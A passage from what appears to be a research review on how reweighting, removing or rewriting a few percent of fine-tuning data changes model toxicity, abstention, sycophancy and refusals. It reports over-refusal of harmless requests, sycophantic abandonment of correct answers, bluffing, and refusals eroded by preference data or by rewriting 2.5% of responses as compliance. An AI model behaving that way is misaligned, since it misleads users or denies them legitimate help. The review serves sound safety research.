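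Coalson and colleagues trained four models of up to about a billion parameters this way, on a billion tokens of web text. For each test prompt, they sampled 25 completions and recorded the highest toxicity score. The average of these scores fell by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5, and the share of prompts with at least one toxic completion fell by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

It would be wrong to credit the whole improvement to the switch from documents to tokens, because the targets and the operation changed as well. Results for the model with 410 million parameters help to separate these:

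| Change to the training data | Prompts with at least one toxic completion |
|---|---|
| None | 58% |
| Replace documents that a toxicity classifier flags | 33% |
| Selected tokens, weight 0 | 26% |
| Selected tokens, weight −1 | 9% |
| Weight −1, without neighbouring tokens | 43% |
| Weight −1, two neighbours on each side | 45% |

Ignoring the selected tokens worked somewhat better than replacing whole documents, and giving them a negative weight worked much better still. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Including one neighbouring token on each side worked far better than including none or two, and with weights below −1 the models began to repeat tokens endlessly.

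The same classifier, Detoxify, chose the target completions and measured the results, which may exaggerate the method's effect. A different classifier, built to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, measured reductions of only 2.1 to 2.8 times on the same benchmark. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text. The Llama model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 29%. This side effect almost disappeared when Coalson and colleagues used the method to train finished models further.

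Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, compare filtering by document and by token more cleanly, although they removed a capability, not a disposition. They trained classifiers to recognise medical text and then removed either whole documents or only the medical tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to ability in biology. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing documents.

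In chatbot training, the usual unit is one response, which is often short enough to treat as a whole. But if a response contained three paragraphs of confident explanation and one sentence admitting uncertainty, doubling the weight of the whole response would strengthen both.

### Scores that follow the wording

Two conversations can share a topic and style but teach opposite behaviours. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) used *DATE-LM*, their benchmark for attribution methods, to test whether scores can tell such conversations apart. They hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and used each score to find them. In a harder version, they added conversations in which a similar unsafe request gets a safe response, such as a refusal. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over several datasets. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one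 scores about 0.01 or less. The gradient and activation scores come from a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Score | Without safe look-alikes | With safe look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Activation similarity | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| LESS | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Gradient cosine similarity | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| EK-FAC | 0.61 | 0.33 |

The look-alikes barely affected the two classifiers, but the other scores ranked many of the safe responses as unsafe. A developer who used such a ranking to remove unsafe data would also remove examples that teach refusal. OpenAI's moderation tool, also a classifier, scored only 0.27 even without the look-alikes. The benchmark did not include a general language model as a grader, so it offers no evidence on how one would compare.

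Yu, Wang and colleagues traced invented facts instead of dispositions in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They taught a model functions that each always return one fixed value, then looked for the documents that had taught each function. When the number of documents per function rose from one to 50, the share that TRAK found fell from about 90% to less than 10%, and the share that EK-FAC found fell from 70% to 45%. When they added irrelevant documents phrased like the test question, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. Plain keyword search did well because every function had a unique name, but few dispositions would have a unique term to search for.

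The problem arose partly because only a few tokens in each document carried the fact, and averaging over the document diluted them. The loss also contributed, because the gradient of −log p contains a factor of 1 − p, so tokens that the model already predicts confidently contribute little to the gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and kept only the ten highest-scoring tokens per document. With both changes, the gradient dot product found 100% of the correct documents in one test with distractors, up from 1%.

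This correction probably suits removal better than upweighting, because the factor 1 − p also made the toy model's prediction right for refusals it had already learned well.

Large gradients can also make attribution look more precise than it is. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines attribution in reinforcement learning, using a planted behaviour with a known source. Ranking training steps by gradient size alone, without any information about the behaviour, reproduced most of the apparent precision in finding the responsible steps. A developer can check for this problem by comparing the selected examples with others that have equally large gradients.

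### Explanations for a ranking

Matlin and colleagues point out that a label for what the top-scoring conversations have in common is only a hypothesis about what causes the behavior, since the structure of the text, its source or shared words could produce the same scores. For example, if the top 1,600 conversations are mostly short, cautious answers, that doesn't establish that cautious wording causes abstention.

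Plausible explanations can easily be wrong. When Paulo and colleagues removed the 20% of bad advice that WildGuard rated most harmful, the misalignment rate did not change significantly, even though one might expect the most harmful advice to cause the most misalignment. To test the idea about cautious wording, the developer could take conversations that were not part of the ranking, make half of the answers more cautious while keeping their length and content the same, and train one model on each half. If both models abstain equally often, something else about the original 1,600 conversations caused their scores.

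## Truthfulness: repeating, removing and rewriting compared

A ranking of the training data is useful only if changing the top-ranked examples changes the model. Truthfulness covers both whether a model's answers are true and whether it abstains when it should. A model that abstains more does not necessarily give more true answers.

Luo and colleagues measured abstention in the most direct comparison so far of upweighting, removing and rewriting the same few percent of fine-tuning data.

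### Four changes to the same conversations

The 64,000 conversations came from the public Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix. Luo and colleagues ranked them by influence on the 300 abstaining answers and took the top 1,600 and the bottom 1,600 as separate groups. In one conversation from the top group, a user asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the response declines because she is fictional. The bluff about Luxaeterna came from the bottom group. For each group, they tested doubling its weight, removing it, and rewriting its responses in two ways. Aligned rewriting replaced each response with one of 80 stock sentences that decline to answer. Opposed rewriting replaced each response with one of 20 stock sentences such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

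As a control, they made the same changes to random sets of 1,600. They trained the base models of OLMo2-1B, Qwen3.5-2B, Gemma3-4B and OLMo2-7B for one pass on each version of the data. They tested abstention on 1,800 prompts from AbstentionBench, with another language model as judge.

Doubling or deleting groups of training examples did not reliably change abstention in the direction the influence scores predicted. Doubling the top group or deleting the bottom group should have raised abstention, and doubling the bottom group or deleting the top group should have lowered it. The effects were small and unstable, and the last two changes sometimes raised abstention instead. Using other weights, or changing 1.25% or 5% of the data instead of 2.5%, did not produce a consistent pattern either. Luo and colleagues show these results only as curves, without final rates.

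Rewriting worked much better. The table shows recall (the share of unanswerable prompts on which the model abstained) at the end of training with aligned rewriting.

| Model | No change | Rewrite random examples | Rewrite top group | Rewrite bottom group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo2-7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

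Rewriting the chosen examples added between 7 and 21 points, compared with at most 5.5 for random examples. The bottom group worked best in three of the models, but in Gemma it did only two points better than random examples. Luo and colleagues seem to have trained each chosen group only once, so a gap that small could be noise. The effect of rewriting also grew as the number of examples rose from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200.

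Opposed rewriting lowered abstention in all four models, again by more than the same change to random examples. The models may not have learned to bluff, however, because the stock sentences contain a promise to comply but no answer, and a model that only repeated one would count as not abstaining.

### More abstention on answerable questions too

Luo and colleagues say aligned rewriting carries a "minor over-refusal penalty", but their figures suggest a larger one. When they rewrote the bottom group for OLMo2-7B, recall rose by 16 points and precision fell from 77% to 68%. Accuracy, apparently the share of all prompts on which the model chose correctly between answering and abstaining, stayed at 70%. The model must therefore also have abstained on many more answerable prompts, and the reported averages imply a rise from roughly 11% to roughly 25%. Rewriting mostly made the model abstain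 more often, and only slightly improved its ability to tell when it should.

The effect varied more between kinds of unanswerable question. Abstention rose most on questions with no known answer or a false premise, which made up most of the 300 targets. On questions that leave out necessary context, like the one about a dog's medicine, rewriting the chosen examples often raised abstention less than rewriting random ones. OLMo2-1B lost about 2.5 percentage points on GSM8K, a school maths test, but lost as much after random rewriting.

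### Why the original responses had so little effect

To see how rewriting changes an example's effect on the model, Luo and colleagues recalculated the influence scores with the same prompts and the new abstaining responses. The scores rose sharply, and the bottom group's scores changed from negative to positive.

This helps explain why rewriting was so effective, but not why doubling and deletion had no reliable effect. Influence functions may have predicted the results of retraining badly, as they did for Bae and colleagues' image classifiers. The model may also have learned much the same thing from the other 62,400 conversations as from the chosen ones, or the log-probability of the 300 target answers may have been a poor proxy for abstention. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

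In OLMo2-1B, rewriting conversations chosen by influence score had larger effects than rewriting those chosen by TRAK, simple gradient scores or the loss. Ignoring the sign of the influence score worked about as well as using it. The scores were apparently good for identifying conversations relevant to abstention, even though they were bad for predicting the effect of giving the original responses more weight.

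A probe for unanswerable prompts gave similar results. The 1,600 conversations with the highest probe scores worked about as well as the influence-selected ones for opposed rewriting, but they added little under aligned rewriting. Many of them probably already contained an abstaining response, so aligned rewriting only replaced it with another. This suggests a rule that takes less compute, which is to find unanswerable prompts with confident responses and rewrite those responses. A language model could do the search, but Luo and colleagues did not use one as a selector.

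Another way to save computing time was to rank the data with OLMo2-1B and use that ranking for the other three models. Rewriting the examples selected this way still generally had much larger effects than rewriting random examples.

### The same test on refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. They ranked the data by its influence on refusals of 300 harmful prompts and used stock responses that mention safety rules. The mix already contained safety training, so they focused on the early part of the run, when safety scores were still rising. Higher scores in the table should mean better behaviour.

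| Change | WildJailbreak (harmful prompts) | WildGuard | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.937 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Double any group | 0.779–0.793 | 0.924–0.935 | 0.816–0.863 | 0.524–0.544 |
| Delete any group | 0.763–0.784 | 0.921–0.947 | 0.806–0.825 | 0.472–0.600 |
| Rewrite top group as refusals | 0.880 | 0.952 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as refusals | 0.795 | 0.917 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
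| Rewrite top group as compliance | 0.334 | 0.514 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples as compliance | 0.346 | 0.677 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Doubling and deleting examples again had little effect. Rewriting responses as compliance lowered the scores a great deal. On WildJailbreak, it hardly mattered which examples Luo and colleagues chose, since rewriting random ones brought the score down to 0.346 and rewriting the top group brought it down to 0.334. Anyone who can replace 2.5% of the responses can apparently remove more than half of the refusals on that test without any data attribution. The choice mattered more on WildGuard and HarmBench, where rewriting the top group lowered the scores by 16 to 22 points more than rewriting random examples did.

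XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its score halved when the top group became refusals, which Luo and colleagues interpret as over-refusal. That is plausible, but the score fell to the same 0.252 when the top group became compliance, which should not make a model refuse more. Scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 0.644 to 0.764 with added refusals and fell to 0.288 with added compliance, the opposite of what a measure of over-refusal should do. Some over-refusal seems likely, but these scores don't measure it reliably.

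### Facts the model has not learned

Fine-tuning on a true response can make a model less accurate if the model never learned the fact during pretraining, because it trains the model to state something it has no basis for. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked the base model each question many times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

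The model learned the unknown facts slowly. If training stopped at its best point, after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of them, and leaving them out made almost no difference. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on the test questions was lower the more unknown facts the data contained. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the pattern with an equation:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

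Here k and u are the known and unknown facts that the model has learned, each as a share of the dataset, and accuracy is in percent. Replacing known facts with unknown ones in 2.5% of the data would lower accuracy by only about 0.4 points, according to this equation. That is an extrapolation, because the experiments used much larger shares, such as 50%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in newer models and measured it more directly. They tested facts that the model reliably knew before fine-tuning and that were not in the fine-tuning data. When they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on these held-out facts rose to 93%, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown ones. When they used only the known facts, accuracy ended at 96%.

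The two papers disagree about the cause. Gekhman and colleagues found that learning unknown facts about places hurt answers to unrelated questions, such as who founded a company. They concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowing. Kaplan and colleagues instead blame interference between similar facts. They taught models invented facts about made-up names. The models forgot a lot when the names resembled real ones, such as a city called Bergadena, but almost nothing when the names were random strings of letters and digits, even with a million new facts. A habit of guessing should have formed in both cases, so this is good evidence that interference causes most of the forgetting in their setting.

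If interference is the cause, a developer may not have to remove the unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's output probabilities close to those of an earlier copy. With the penalty, accuracy on held-out facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. They also tried 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset. After standard training on these examples, accuracy was 7.4 points below the best in any run, but only 2.6 points below that of the untuned model.

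*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that hallucination depends more on how unfamiliar one type of knowledge is than on the total amount of new knowledge, so the overall share of unknown facts may also be the wrong thing to measure. A few percent of the data could matter if it contained everything the model sees on one subject, though that is a guess. The same paper found that a small amount of known material late in training substantially reduced hallucination. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), mixing in known facts helped only partly.

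Selecting data for quality can make a model hallucinate more, because expert responses often contain facts the model has not learned. *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) therefore proposes selecting instruction data that matches what the model already knows.

### Replacing unknown facts with "I don't know"

Gekhman and colleagues also tried rewriting. In a dataset where 50% of the facts were unknown to the model, they replaced the answers to questions about those facts with "I don't know". Accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43.0% to 61.8%, but it now answered only 58.7% of them all. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 36 right and 22 wrong, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before the change. Whether the large drop in false statements justifies the loss of some correct answers depends on how harmful errors are.

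It also matters which answers the developer replaces. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three versions of a trivia dataset. The first had only true answers. The second had "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, and the third had the same number of "I don't know" answers on randomly chosen questions. As test questions became less familiar, the model trained on the first version guessed wrongly more often, while the model trained on the second declined to answer more often. The model trained on the third declined about equally often whether or not it was likely to know the answer.

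Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model cannot easily learn the right answer to an unfamiliar training question, so it learns what answers to such questions usually look like. They also tested this with multiple-choice questions. When the answers to unfamiliar training questions were always B or C, the model guessed B or C on unfamiliar test questions.

Both papers are from 2024, and each used a single model and changed a large part of the data. They support Luo and colleagues' finding that the choice of examples matters for rewriting, but they do not show that changing 2.5% of the data is enough.

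### How small a share is enough

Reinforcement learning can make a model less willing to abstain. In Kirichenko and colleagues' tests, training for reasoning lowered abstention by 24% on average. One likely reason is that the training problems all have answers, so admitting ignorance never earns a reward. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, replaced some of 40,000 maths problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the reply "I don't know" on those. This changes the prompts as well as the correct responses, so it is not strictly reweighting or rewriting.

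Replacing 1% of the problems, or 400, had little effect. With 10% replaced, three of the four models went from almost never declining new unanswerable maths problems to declining 73–90% of them. The fourth, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, needed 30%. Accuracy on answerable maths mostly fell by 5 points or less, but by up to 10 on a small set of competition problems.

The models also learned to decline unanswerable factual questions, two of them at least 94% of the time. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But all of the answerable test questions were maths problems, so a model that declined nearly every factual question would have received the same score.

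A smaller share can apparently do harm. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary instruction data. They measured honesty by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked neutrally. Adding 1% of bad advice lowered the honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the models before fine-tuning. The experiment added new text rather than reweighting existing text, and the comparison data had no correct medical advice in place of the bad advice. Results on a second benchmark were erratic. For example, Llama's deception rate was lower with 5% bad advice than with none.

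No study in this group isolates how reweighting a few percent of the data affects whether a model's statements are true. Luo and colleagues isolate the effects of the share of data changed and the operation used, but they measure abstention. The work on unfamiliar facts measures accuracy but changes much more of the data.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy can also make a model abandon a correct answer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 1,000 questions that all the tested models answered correctly at first. When a simulated user objected, for instance with "Are you sure?", OLMo 3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference tuning.

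Of about 260,000 preference pairs, only 11 involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed sycophantic agreement. For nearly half of the pairs, the developers took the preferred response from a large Qwen3 model and the rejected response from a small one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a sycophantic agreement rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%.

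Blank and colleagues used a probe to find the pairs that seemed most responsible and deleted up to 60,000 of them, but the rate did not fall. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs were enough to produce the full effect. Removal worked better on planted false facts, such as an Italian cheese coming from Canada. Jiao and colleagues got a model to repeat such facts less often by removing the ten highest-ranked examples for each subject. Filtering also reduced sycophancy in Kowal and colleagues' experiments, but half of their training responses were openly bad. Removal seems to work only when a limited number of examples cause the behavior.

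It is still unclear which training stage contributes most to sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the evidence implicating preference tuning as mostly observational. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models on three benchmarks after each training stage. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference tuning. The rate at which OLMo 3 gave up correct answers rose only from 60.5% to 63.8% during preference tuning.

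These results conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues used increasingly forceful objections, up to ones with citations, and the model had already lost most of its resistance to them before preference tuning began. Blank and colleagues used single short objections, which leave more room for sycophancy to increase. Both groups also found that another model, Tülu 3, became slightly less likely to give up correct answers during preference tuning. Its developers had drawn the preferred responses from many models. When Blank and colleagues replaced the responses with ones from the large and small Qwen3 models, sycophancy more than doubled. How developers produce the preference data therefore seems to matter more than whether they use preference tuning.

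Different kinds of sycophancy also appear at different stages of training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that base models already shift towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shift more if the suggestion comes from a professor. Base models largely kept their answer when a user only objected afterwards, but every model with further training gave in more often. A developer who uses fine-tuning data to reduce the first behaviour is therefore trying to undo something learned in pretraining. Neither Yao and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues changed the data and retrained, so their results locate the behaviour but don't show which examples cause it.

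### Choosing an operation

Upweighting makes most sense when the responses in the training data are already right and the model has not yet learned from them. Given Luo and colleagues' results, upweighting seems an unreliable way to teach a model to abstain, even when the training examples are ranked well.

Removal suits identifiable mistakes, such as planted false facts, and true facts that the model would learn at the expense of others. When the problem is facts the model doesn't already know, stopping training early can have the same effect, but a developer who trains on many tasks at once may not find a stopping point that suits them all. Removal also discards the prompt, whereas rewriting can keep an unanswerable prompt and replace its bad response.

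Rewriting has the strongest evidence for changing when a model abstains, but the developer has to know the right response, and whether "I don't know" is right depends on what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues generated 170 answers per question, more than 15 million in all, to find out which facts one model knew. A larger model would probably know some of the facts classed as unknown, so the same rewritten data would teach it to say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Evaluations should therefore count correct answers lost as well as errors avoided, and include answerable questions on the same subjects as the unanswerable ones.

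## Strengthening or weakening refusals

Deleting the fine-tuning examples most relevant to refusals had little effect in Luo and colleagues' runs. But Rosser and Lee found that filtering did change refusals in a simplified version of OLMo 3's fine-tuning, while barely changing most other traits. The most detailed case involves preference tuning. In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) traced a loss of refusals in OLMo 2 7B to particular preference pairs, changed those pairs and repeated the training.

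### A side effect of preference tuning

OLMo 2 has public checkpoints from before and after preference tuning. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95 of 100 attempts.

Other formatting instructions had a similar effect. Xiao and Aranguri took 120 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, each combining a harmful request with an instruction about length, tone or format. They sampled 100 replies to each prompt and used GPT-5-mini to judge them. The share of harmful replies rose sharply between the two checkpoints, and rose even more in the 32-billion-parameter model. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so it tests data attribution more realistically than a poisoned dataset does.

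The way the developers made the preference data may explain it. For each prompt, they collected answers from several of 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. They used the highest-graded answer as the preferred response and a random other answer as the rejected response. A grader that rewards following instructions might prefer a harmful 50-word answer to a refusal, but Xiao and Aranguri did not test this.

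### The behaviour vector and the datapoint vector

To find the pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri first collected clear examples of the behaviour. They had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests, then sampled replies from both checkpoints with and without added formatting instructions. They kept the 150 prompts that produced harmful replies only from the later checkpoint and only with a formatting instruction.

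They then ran both checkpoints' replies through the earlier checkpoint and averaged its activations over the tokens of each reply. The difference is the behaviour vector:

behaviour vector = activations for the later checkpoint's reply − activations for the earlier checkpoint's reply

The researchers used the average of the 150 vectors as the probe. To check it, they added it to the earlier checkpoint's activations while that model generated text. The model then complied much more often with harmful requests that had formatting instructions, but hardly more often with the same requests without them. The probe therefore seems to capture this particular behaviour rather than harmfulness in general.

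Each preference pair gets a vector of the same kind, also from the earlier checkpoint:

datapoint vector = activations for the preferred response − activations for the rejected response

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its datapoint vector and the probe. A high score means the pair favours the change that preference tuning produced. In one of the five highest-scoring pairs, the prompt asks for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. The preferred response is the poem, and the rejected one is a refusal.

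### Removing pairs, swapping labels and dropping sources

Xiao and Aranguri changed the data in three ways and repeated preference tuning from the earlier checkpoint each time. The table compares the results with a run on the original data.

| Change to the preference data | Reduction in harmful replies | Effect on maths score |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs | 63% | None noticeable |
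| Swap preferred and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% | Small drop |
| Drop every pair involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change |

The 30,000 pairs are 8% of the 378,000 in the dataset. Swapping labels probably worked better than removal because it reverses what the pairs teach. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), computes a margin m for each pair. This measures how much more training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response than that of the rejected one. Training lowers

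−log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

Swapping the labels of a pair replaces m with −m. Because m is zero at the start of training, the swapped pair's gradient is then exactly the negative of the original. Swapping a pair is therefore initially equivalent to giving it a weight of −1, like the one Coalson and colleagues gave to toxic tokens, whereas removing it is equivalent to a weight of 0.

Dropping four source models had the largest effect, but it probably changed much more of the data. If all 20 models appeared equally often, about 37% of the pairs would contain a response from at least one of the four. Different ranking methods picked different sets of four, and the best set came from a probe variant that compared each pair with each of the 150 behaviour vectors and took the highest similarity.

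Xiao and Aranguri compared the probe with two other ways of ranking pairs. One scored each pair by the difference between GPT-5-mini's toxicity ratings of the two responses. The other adapted LESS, the gradient method, to preference pairs. The probe did best when they removed 30,000 pairs, but both alternatives beat it when they removed 3,000, the smallest number they tested. A developer who wants to remove less than 1% of the data may therefore do better with a model's ratings or a gradient method.

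Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge. The $30 excludes building the probe, which involved sampling and grading about 3.2 million replies. The grading alone would cost about $2,100 at the judge's price per response. The gradient method has the same extra cost because it used the same 150 prompts, but the judge needs only written instructions. For a single behaviour, the judge could be the cheapest of the three unless the developer finds suitable prompts with far fewer samples.

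The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. Xiao and Aranguri report in their main text that removing the pairs did not hurt performance on XSTest, but their appendix reports that removing and swapping the pairs both slightly increased over-refusal. XSTest is also a poor match for this behaviour because its prompts are mostly short questions. A closer test would use harmless requests with formatting instructions, such as a request for a message congratulating a competitor in no more than 50 words.

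### Similar problems in other preference data

Other preference datasets have weakened refusals too. Xiao and Aranguri did their work at Goodfire, an interpretability company whose *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) examines Dolci, the 260,000 preference pairs behind OLMo 3, and the preference data for Tülu 3. Training on either dataset improved general performance but made models more likely to answer harmful requests. In many of the pairs responsible, the prompt presents a harmful request as fiction, the preferred response complies, and the rejected response refuses. Goodfire, which now sells a tool for debugging training data, reports that targeted changes to the data or the training gave a similar performance gain without the loss of safety.

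Ai2 (2026), the institute that develops OLMo, is more cautious and says Goodfire traced part of the loss to such pairs. It also notes that the work depended on public access to the individual responses, intermediate checkpoints and training recipe. Outsiders have none of these for most commercial models.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found the same pattern in OLMo 3 7B. Safety-related values became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during preference tuning. They could partly predict the changes in values before any preference tuning, using differences in activations between the two responses in each pair, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes. Developers who test refusals only after supervised fine-tuning could miss a problem that preference tuning introduces.

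### How many safety examples are enough

Developers can also strengthen refusals by adding safety examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general instructions and fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each mixture. This increased the share of safety data by adding new documents rather than reweighting existing ones. The safety prompts came from attempts to provoke harmful replies from chatbots, and GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

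Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe replies to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the data. Using 500 to 1,000 examples, or 2.4% to 4.8%, reduced it substantially, with no loss on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, or 9%, the model was overcautious on more than half of 50 harmless prompts such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Results for LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B were similar.

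The form of the examples mattered as well as their number. Safety examples phrased as questions were less effective than those phrased as instructions at stopping the model from following harmful instructions. A dataset with many safety examples can therefore cover users' requests less well than their number suggests.

These doses may not suit newer models, since Bianchi and colleagues started from models with no safety training. Developers now often use larger doses. *Genesis Steering* (Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning mix, or 12%, come from safety datasets. Some of these are harmless requests with helpful answers, so the share of refusals is smaller.

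### Harmless data that erodes refusals

Fine-tuning a language model on a small, harmless dataset can make it refuse fewer harmful requests. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) produced 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, each trained on 1,600 ordinary examples. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

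General instruction data weakened refusals the most. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually had little effect, but the maths problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in OLMo 2 13B. Developers therefore can't assume that a narrow, technical dataset is safe for every model. Even runs that differed only in their random seed ended up a median of 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

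To look for the cause, Cao and colleagues fitted probes to each original chat model and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last token before the reply, the representations of harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and further in models that had lost more refusals. The fine-tuned models apparently still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests but used it less when starting a reply.

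This may be why small amounts of data have such large effects on refusals. The fine-tuning that weakens refusals and the safety examples that restore them would not have to teach the model what is harmful. This is an inference, because a probe shows what information is present in the activations but not how the model uses it.

### Protecting refusals with 1% safety data

A developer who fine-tunes a chat model can mix in safety examples to preserve its refusals. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with one safety example for every 100 task examples. They fine-tuned three chat models on seven tasks, including maths, code and translation. The table gives the average percentage of harmful prompts that got an unsafe answer.

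| Safety data added (1%) | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 19% | 79% |
| BeaverTails, random examples | 59% | 50% | 88% |
| BeaverTails, refusals only, balanced by type of harm | 28% | 23% | 72% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 14% | 12% | 62% |
| Aegis, random examples | 7.5% | 14% | 38% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30% |

Like Aegis, BeaverTails is a public safety dataset, but adding random examples from it made all three models less safe than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy examples. Keeping only responses that a classifier identified as refusals, and balancing them by type of harm, removed most of the damage, but Llama and Qwen were still slightly less safe than with no added data.

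DataRx, Zhang and colleagues' selection method, also uses only refusals of harmful requests. It measures how closely the stored response resembles a refusal in the model's activations, then subtracts the same measurement for the model's own reply to that prompt. An example scores highly if the stored response refuses and the model would have complied. The score is similar to the Projection Difference score that Kowal and colleagues use for persona traits.

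In one test with 100 Aegis examples, Llama gave unsafe answers to 3.4% of harmful prompts when Zhang and colleagues ranked examples by the score of the stored response alone. The rate fell to 0.7% when they also subtracted the score of Llama's own reply. This fits the earlier point that upweighting has little effect when a model already shows a behaviour.

The choice of dataset still mattered more than the ranking method. Random Aegis examples protected Llama and Mistral better than the best selection from BeaverTails, and protected Qwen nearly as well. Length is a poor sign of quality in safety data, since choosing the longest safety responses raised Llama's rate of unsafe answers to 54% even with Aegis.

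### Over-refusal

Models that refuse more harmful requests often refuse more harmless ones too. In an extreme example, *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. Unsafe replies on a broader set of tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but over-refusal on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%.

Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on what users ask. Suppose a chatbot gets 10,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 200 are harmless but sound dangerous. At these rates, the training would prevent two or three harmful replies and make the chatbot refuse 144 more harmless requests. This might be a good trade if the harmful replies would have been instructions for making a weapon, but a bad one if they would have been rude jokes.

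Researchers can measure both effects with matched prompts, which share wording but differ in intent. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) gives the example of "How do I blow up a house?" and "How do I blow up a balloon?" A model that has learned to react to the words will refuse both. Harmless test prompts about cooking or holidays would not reveal this problem.

Kim and Kim found that over-refusal depends heavily on how the safety responses are written. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 general examples and 256 safety examples, so safety examples were always 20% of the data. They kept the safety prompts and changed only the responses, so the experiment tests the effect of rewriting. A typical safety response opens with a stock refusal and then gives a reason. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B answered test prompts after training on different versions of the responses.

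| Safety responses in training | Harmful prompts answered | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% | 39–41% |
| Stock refusal only | 2–3% | 44–48% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2–4% | 54–60% |
| Reason only | 2–6% | 60–71% |
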